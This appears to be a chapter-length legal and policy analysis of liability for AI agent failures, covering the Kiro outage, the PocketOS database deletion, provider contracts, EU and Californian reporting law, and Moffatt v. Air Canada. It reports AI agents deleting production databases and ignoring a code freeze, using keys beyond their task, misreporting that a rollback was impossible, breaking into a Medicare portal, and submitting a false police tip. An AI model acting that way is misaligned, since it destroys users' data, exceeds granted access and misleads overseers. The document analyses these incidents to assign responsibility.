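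The two accounts are largely compatible. Amazon didn't deny in its reply that Kiro made the changes. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them, and that the engineers had skipped the usual approval by a second person. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". So the permissions allowed the deletion, the agent chose it, and no second person checked it. If any one of these had been different, the outage would probably not have happened.

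Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but that doesn't show that a person would have. Comparing the two requires knowing how often engineers make such mistakes with and without an agent. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures.

The companies also disagree about the earlier disruption. The newspaper quoted Amazon as saying that user error was the cause "in both instances", but in its published reply Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true, because Amazon had told the newspaper that the earlier disruption didn't affect a customer-facing AWS service.

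Even if user error caused the disruption, as Amazon says, the responsibility stays with Amazon, which supplied Kiro, ran the infrastructure and employed the engineer. It had also set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. After the disruption, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access and added staff training. An individual engineer could not have introduced these safeguards for the whole company.

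Amazon acknowledged this more clearly after the retail-site incidents in March, saying its systems had "allowed an engineering team user error to have broader impact" than it should have (Fortune, 2026).

### The argument over PocketOS

Crane blamed the PocketOS deletion on failures by Cursor, by Railway and in backup design. He postponed the question of the model's share of the blame and did not list PocketOS among the causes. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, who instead blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a full-access token. Cooper also conceded that the agent had used an old part of the API that lacked Railway's usual delay on deletions.

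Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, objects that the word "rogue" doesn't explain how a system acquired the power to cause harm. Here, an explanation has to include the token and the missing delay, which PocketOS and Railway controlled.

Several of the competing claims can be checked against each other:

- **The token.** The two sides largely agree here, since Railway's Abdelwahab conceded that the right choice of token wasn't obvious.
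- **The API.** Abdelwahab writes that the API treated the agent's request like one from any script, and that customers' automated software relied on this. That is a good reason to change an API carefully. But Railway already delayed deletions in its dashboard, so it knew that customers delete things by mistake.
- **The backups.** Crane objects to where Railway kept the backups, but he also quotes Railway's documentation, which states that wiping a volume deletes them. PocketOS could have found this out. Railway could equally have put the warning next to the backup button, or used another word for a copy that disappears with the original.
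- **The editor.** Crane quotes Cursor's description of guardrails that "can stop" tool calls from altering or destroying production environments. He also writes that a Cursor employee had acknowledged a critical bug in a restricted mode in December 2025. A known bug in another mode doesn't establish why the guardrails failed in his case.

Each company could point to a real failure at another company, because any one of several safeguards would have prevented the deletion or made it easy to reverse.

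### What the contracts assign

The contracts put most of this risk on the customer. For agents that OpenAI calls dots, its *Service terms* (2026) state, "You are responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf." The user must also set appropriate limits, review what the agents do and report payment errors to the bank or payment provider. OpenAI added these duties on 30 September 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. Users also connect other companies' apps to ChatGPT at their own risk.

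Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require business customers to judge whether an output suits their purpose and where a person should review it. Anthropic provides the service "as is" and takes no responsibility for features that third parties offer through it.

If the customer has a valid claim, the terms limit what it can recover. Neither side owes the other for indirect losses, including lost profits and lost data, and the total is limited to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the shop had written its own harness and paid Anthropic €60 a month, it could recover at most €720, about 6% of the €11,400 it lost over the holiday weekend. It would probably recover nothing, because the model had correctly applied the policy it received.

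Anthropic caps its liability at a lower amount for test versions of a service. It owes at most $1,000 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is less, so a customer that pays $200,000 a year could recover only $1,000.

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal claims and costs. Anthropic promises to defend paying customers against claims that their authorised use of the service infringes intellectual property. The indemnity excludes claims that arise from combining the service with other companies' technology, as most agents do. If the assistant sends a customer's address to a stranger and the customer sues the shop, the indemnity doesn't apply because the claim isn't about intellectual property.

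The customer also promises to defend Anthropic against outsiders' claims related to the data the customer supplied, unless the claim arises from Anthropic's own misconduct or breach. If the woman sued Anthropic over her address, the shop might have to pay for Anthropic's defence. The 12-month limit doesn't apply to indemnities.

Other contracts make different exceptions. An older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* has the same 12-month limit but does not apply it to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Anthropic's terms exempt only indemnities from their limit. Both limits apply only as far as the law permits.

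The shop in the earlier examples has no contract with the model developer. It pays the support-software firm, which pays the developer. Each contract can have its own limit, so the shop needs to read the firm's terms first.

Cloud companies have long divided security duties with their customers, an arrangement they call "shared responsibility". The provider protects the data centres and the platform, while the customer looks after its own accounts, data and settings. This works reasonably well for a stolen laptop or a broken server. Responsibility is less clear for a token with too much access, because the customer chose the token from options the provider designed. Vercel, which hosts websites, resolves this in its own favour through its updated marketplace terms, under which third-party tools count as a customer's authorised users and their actions bind the customer.

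Insurance may cover some of the losses that the contracts leave with the shop, depending on the policy's wording. A policy against theft or hacking might not cover the kettle refunds, because nobody stole anything and the assistant used a valid key. The shop should describe that weekend to its insurer and ask for a written answer on whether the policy would pay, whether it excludes losses caused by AI, and whether it requires controls such as a daily refund limit.

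### Which party should carry the duty

The case for holding the deployer, here the shop, responsible is that only the shop knew it had shortened its return period, and the shop decided to let software pay refunds. The shop also benefits from the assistant's work. If suppliers had to pay for every mistake, a deployer would have less reason to set a daily limit or remove an old document.

PocketOS is a harder case for this argument because it didn't know what its token could do. Jason Lemkin, whose database Replit's agent deleted, did know the danger and had declared a freeze, but he had no setting to enforce it. Fortune (2025) quotes a comment asking how anyone could use the tool in production "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database".

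Defenders of deployer responsibility can rightly point out that PocketOS could have tested the token and that Lemkin could have kept the agent away from live data. But testing takes a lot of work in total if every customer has to do it. If a provider has 5,000 customers and each needs two hours to find out what its tokens can do, that takes 10,000 hours. The provider could instead list the allowed operations on the page where customers create a token, which might take one engineer a week.

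Model developers also benefit from scale. A developer can learn from many customers that its model uses keys from unrelated files, and train the next version to ask before using them. That helps deployers who have never heard of the problem. It would also have helped PocketOS, which had added its own safety rules and was using what Crane considered the best model on sale.

A model's developer often can't see the facts that make an action harmful. In Salomon and colleagues' example, a command harmlessly deleted temporary tables for three software developers. The same command would have been disastrous if it had deleted a table of customer records. A model trained to refuse all such commands would be useless for the software developers' work, and one trained to ask every time would add to approval fatigue. The model's developer may not even receive the conversation if the customer uses the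 model through a cloud company.

Developers can't reasonably be expected to know whether a shop's return policy is current, but they can be expected to correct model behaviour that is bad in almost any setting. Examples include using a key found in an unrelated file and telling the user, without checking, that a rollback is impossible. Anthropic's right to review the use of Covered Models also gives it evidence about such errors.

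Tool providers can protect customers without relying on the model or on the customer's attention. When Railway added its 48-hour delay to the API, the delay applied to every agent, script and employee that deleted a volume through it. Railway didn't need to know which volumes mattered, because customers could undo any deletion during the delay.

A delay is less useful when the harm comes from an action that looks normal. The payment company saw a valid key, a real order and the right amount for each kettle refund. It could not know that the return period had ended, and holding every refund for two days would annoy customers who were owed their money. Strict defaults can also be too coarse for what a customer needs. At the time of Abdelwahab's post, Railway's "Guardrails" feature let administrators block only two kinds of action, both related to making services public, so a customer who wanted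 to forbid deletions needed another way to do it.

The provider could still offer the missing control. A payment company can't know the shop's return period, but it can let the shop set a maximum refund amount per key and a daily total. A shop that ignores those limits has a weaker complaint, but if the company offers only full-access keys, it has a much weaker argument that the shop chose that access.

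The parties can also agree to divide responsibility differently. Loyal Agents, a project that collects providers' terms, points out that a company selling an agent can accept limited duties to its customers even if the model developer accepts none. For example, the support-software firm could promise to reimburse the shop for any refund its harness issues after the deadline the shop entered. The shop would remain responsible for entering the right deadline, and the firm would have a financial reason to build the check.

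## What the law requires of developers and deployers

A contract can divide the cost of a wrong refund between the shop and its suppliers, but it can't change what they owe to a public authority or to an injured person who never signed it. Some laws require a company to report an incident, and others determine who must pay for the harm.

### What counts as a reportable incident

The OECD calls an event an AI incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. In the OECD wording that Ezell and colleagues quote, an event is an "AI hazard" if the harm was only possible. Some voluntary incident databases use broader definitions that include near misses. The OECD doesn't make law, so its definition doesn't require anyone to report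 an event.

The laws that do require reports are narrower. Sidhu and colleagues compare three of these laws and note that none defines the general word "incident".

| Law and term | Who must report | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | The provider of a high-risk system | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise |
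| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | The developer of a frontier model | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by the model | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act, "critical safety incident" | The developer of a frontier model | The same as in California | 72 hours, from January 2027 |

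SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

The European definition requires actual harm. California's does too, with one exception: a model that deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

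The shop's 300 wrong refunds, which cost it €11,400, could count as harm to property under the OECD's definition. The European duty applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or control a power grid, so it doesn't cover a system that refunds kettles. California's duty doesn't apply either, because the shop isn't a frontier developer and no one was hurt.

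The deletion of PocketOS's database also falls outside these laws, because a general coding agent isn't normally a high-risk system and rental bookings are not critical infrastructure. Even if Railway had never recovered the data, nobody would have had to report the loss under an AI law.

Older laws cover some of these failures. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a personal data breach includes the accidental loss or destruction of personal data, whether a person, a script or an agent caused it. The company responsible for the data must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. The company must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high.

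The 72-hour rule could well apply if an agent deleted the shop's customer records and the shop had no backup. It could also apply if the assistant emailed a customer's address to a stranger. The wrong kettle refunds would not be reportable, because the shop lost only money.

### What applies in Europe now

The AI Act takes effect in stages, and the EU has postponed some of the most important ones.

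| Duty | Start |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring | February 2025 |
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | August 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as machinery | Postponed from August 2027 to August 2028 |

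The new dates come from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on the dates in May 2026.

The postponement affects incident reports indirectly. Article 73, which sets the 2-, 10- and 15-day deadlines, is not in the postponed chapter. But it applies to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in that chapter. Until those rules apply, the reporting duty covers few systems.

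Article 55, which already applies, separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The code of practice that many of them have signed adds a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model. A deployer like the shop has no such duty. For now, the main change for its assistant is that customers must be able to tell they are talking to software.

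### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI model broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The experimental model was for internal use only and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. According to OpenAI's statement, quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the model's task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. OpenAI expected it to use published figures.

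The model had trouble finding what it was looking for. It first tried and failed to reach non-public data at another agency, then found a way to make the Medicare portal's server run commands without a password. It read internal files, wrote a small test file and retrieved statistics. The government said the model had not accessed any personal information.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of what followed from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament:

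| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The model gets into the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security flaws |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw |
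| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute learn of it |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public |

The breach went unnoticed for up to 54 days, and OpenAI then waited at least 29 more before telling anyone in Australia. If Europe's 15-day reporting deadline had applied, the report would have been due by 27 August. But the breach probably wouldn't have counted as a "serious incident" in Europe, because it caused no serious harm. It didn't count as a "critical safety incident" in California either, since nobody was injured and there is no sign that the model deceived OpenAI. Marles, the deputy prime minister, called it the first known case of an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to the Australian government's systems, yet it would most likely have fallen outside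 the new AI incident definitions.

The first notice also differed from OpenAI's later account. The September email said OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but the statement of 28 September lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in between. Early reports are often incomplete, so a reporting law should require updates as well as a first notice.

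Albanese said OpenAI took "way too long" to inform the government and that the way it did so was unacceptable, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). That article dates the breach to 18 July, but OpenAI's own account puts it in June. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident".

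OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology before a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had learned to notify people even when its own information is incomplete (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). He also said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately, was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, and would support mandatory reporting.

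The government was responsible for some of the delay. OpenAI's email sat unread for almost 36 hours and took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The official inquiry, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, finds the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It also finds that the government's procedures were built for malicious attacks and not for an incident like this one. A legal deadline for disclosure would help only if the notice also went to an office that knew how to handle it.

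The review recommends that the government consider making AI safety reports mandatory, with a deadline. It lists misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents among the things the reports should cover. On 10 November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could fine companies for failing to notify it "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government hasn't said how many days "rapidly" means.

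It is also considering a new offence for a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. Existing computer crime laws usually require a person to have intended the access or known about it, which is hard to prove if a model chose the method and nobody was watching. Albanese didn't answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had technically broken no law.

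### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police site that asks the public for information. The model submitted the site's form, indicating that it might know something about an unsolved murder.

CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about the false tip on 7 October. That was 81 days after the event. The police then searched the site's records and found that the tip had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police said in a statement that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families" and that technology companies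 must keep their systems from sending false information to the police.

Anthropic published a wider report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), two days after notifying them. The report lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action, and describes the real-world impact of all the known cases as minimal. Anthropic had briefed the White House and each government agency involved, and it told the public that it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

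Better training would help, but the test was the more obvious fault. A model that invents tasks for random live websites will eventually reach a form it shouldn't submit. The harness could have blocked submissions, or Anthropic could have used copies of the pages.

Anthropic's head of safeguards told the Australian inquiry on 6 October, the day before the company notified Philadelphia, that it would have reported a breach of Australian government sites "within a matter of days or sooner". Whether the 81 days contradict this statement depends on when Anthropic discovered the tip. A deadline that starts with discovery gives a company no reason to look for incidents, so a reporting law would also need to require companies to do some checking of old logs.

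The tip caused no injury, so it doesn't meet the Californian or the European definition. This case and the Medicare breach both happened during a developer's own tests. The affected agencies had not bought or deployed anything, and no contract entitled them to be notified.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under the AI Act, a provider is an organisation that develops a system and supplies it under its own name. The shop's support-software firm is probably the provider of the assistant, while the model developer is the provider of a general-purpose model. The payment company supplies a tool that the assistant uses, but that doesn't make it an AI provider. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for private purposes. If the shop had built the assistant itself, it would be both provider and deployer.

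Most duties concern high-risk systems. The provider has to manage risks, write technical documentation, design the system so that people can oversee it, and make it record events automatically. Article 26 gives the deployer a shorter list. It must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- make sure the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose;
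- monitor the system, and suspend it if it appears to present a risk;
- tell the provider and the authorities about a serious incident;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

If these duties covered the shop's assistant, the outdated return policy might breach the third, since the shop controlled that document. With six months of logs, the shop could also have investigated refunds it discovered late.

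Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk. Suppose the shop connects its assistant to the applications inbox to rank candidates for warehouse jobs. Hiring is on the high-risk list, so the shop would become the provider of a high-risk system, even though it changed only a prompt and a connector.

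The original supplier must then help with information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Many suppliers will presumably do so. Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its tools and components, covering the information and access the provider needs to comply. The article exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models, so someone who publishes a free, open-source MCP connector does not need one.

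These requirements are still postponed for high-risk systems. Once they apply, a breach will mainly lead to orders and fines, and the AI Act doesn't specify who must compensate a victim. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025. Compensation therefore depends on national law and EU rules on defective products.

### Software as a defective product

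The revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It makes a manufacturer liable for a defective product without proof of negligence. Software, including AI systems, now counts as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet.

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court considers, among other things, how the product interacts with other products and whether it can learn after its release. Interaction with other products matters a great deal for an agent, because a harness that is safe with a read-only database may be dangerous with a cloud account.

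Manufacturers used to have a strong defence if the defect appeared only after they sold the product. Under the revised directive, they lose that defence when the defect comes from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, provided that the cause was within their control. If a supplier releases an update that accidentally turns off the approval step, and the agent then erases a user's family photos, the supplier can't avoid liability by showing that the version it first sold was safe.

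The directive covers lost data for the first time, but with narrow limits:

- **Who can claim.** Only natural persons can, so a company has no claim.
- **Which data.** It covers destroyed or corrupted data that the person doesn't use for professional purposes.
- **Which loss.** It covers material losses, such as the cost of restoring files. A user who can restore them free of charge from a backup has little to claim.
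- **What it leaves out.** Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy are not enough by themselves.

The directive, a little oddly, treats mixed-use property and mixed-use data differently. Someone who uses a laptop for both work and private letters can claim for damage to the laptop, because the directive excludes only property used exclusively for work. The clause on data has no word like "exclusively", so, read literally, it gives the same person no claim for a folder of personal photos that they also use in their business.

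If a private user does have a claim, the directive makes it easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant records, and it presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can't exclude this liability by contract.

The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the whole product. It would therefore be liable to users injured by an unsafe connector it had copied from a public site.

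### Moffatt v. Air Canada

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt looked for a flight on Air Canada's website. The airline's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. But the answer linked to a page where the airline ruled out the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets, flew and applied in time, but Air Canada refused to pay.

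He brought a claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small disputes. The airline argued that it couldn't be liable for information from one of its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission" and reasoned that a chatbot is just part of the company's website.

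The tribunal then applied the ordinary test for negligent misrepresentation. It found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. The airline argued that he could have followed the link, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. In February 2024 it awarded him 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, which came to about 812 dollars with interest and fees.

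The Air Canada decision does not bind any court, even in British Columbia, and the tribunal itself can decide the next case differently, though people often cite the decision as if it had settled who is responsible for AI. Air Canada provided no information about how its chatbot worked, and the chatbot may not have used a large language model, since the conversation took place before ChatGPT was released. The chatbot also only gave an answer, and had no tool for issuing a refund or cancelling a flight.

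The reasoning is still persuasive because it doesn't depend on the technology. If the shop's assistant tells a customer she has 60 days, and so she waits until day 49, the shop would struggle to argue that she should have read the policy page.

### "The AI did it"

A California statute, AB 316, has applied since January 2026 to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. It bars them from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

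AB 316 only stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that their conduct didn't cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly to blame. The law doesn't give anyone a new right to sue. If the PocketOS dispute came before a Californian court, none of the companies could win just by calling the agent "rogue". Railway could still point to the token in the file, and PocketOS could point to the missing delay on deletions.

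There is very little case law on accidents caused by agents, and the nearest important ruling concerns access. In March 2026 a federal court in California issued a preliminary order that barred Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent that shops for its user, from password-protected parts of Amazon's site. The court thought the user's permission was probably not enough if Amazon had refused access. An appeals court soon put the order on hold. The case could affect any agent that works through a customer's login, but it doesn't decide who pays when an authorised agent deletes the wrong thing.

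### One refund and one database

The customer who returned the kettle received a €38 refund that the return policy no longer allowed. The shop might try to get the money back, since many legal systems let a payer reclaim money paid by mistake. She could answer that the shop's assistant had checked the policy and approved the refund. Rules on automated contracts also help her. In nearly every US state, for example, an electronic agent can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed its actions. The shop would also have to send the kettle back, so a lawsuit would make little sense.

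The shop's claims against its suppliers are no stronger, because the old policy was the shop's own text. The shop can't claim under the Product Liability Directive, because it is a company and its loss is purely financial.

The opposite mistake is legally simpler. A tool had dropped the time zone, so the assistant refused a refund to the Paris customer who returned a toaster on the last permitted day. She has a contract claim for the price of the toaster whether the fault was in the model, the tool or the database, and she doesn't need product liability law.

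For a deleted company database, the answers differ by claimant:

| Claimant | Most likely route | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The company whose data is gone | Its contracts with the suppliers | Liability limits in those contracts |
| A business customer that lost bookings | Its contract with that company | The terms of the contract, and proof of lost profit |
| A driver who arrived to find no car | Her contract with the rental firm | Small sums |
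| A private user whose own files the agent deleted | Product liability in the EU | Whether the agent was defective, and whether she has a backup |

The first two could also sue for negligence, but courts in many countries are reluctant to compensate a claimant for financial losses without injury or physical damage. Whether erased data counts as physical damage varies from place to place.

Courts will have to settle several questions about the product rules. The directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one, but nobody knows how many small updates, or what kind of new model, would count as a substantial modification. A hosted harness, for example, may have first gone on sale in 2025 and changed every week since. It is also unclear how much safety users are entitled to expect from an agent whose supplier warns that it makes mistakes. A supplier can't exclude its liability with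 a warning, though a clear warning may lower the level of safety people can reasonably expect.

The hardest question is how to divide fault when the model issued a harmful command, the deployer had left a powerful token in a file, and the provider accepted the token without asking for confirmation. Under the directive, an injured private user can claim the full amount from any liable manufacturer, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. PocketOS can't use that rule because it is a business. It would have to prove each supplier's fault separately, and each supplier could argue that PocketOS was careless with the token.
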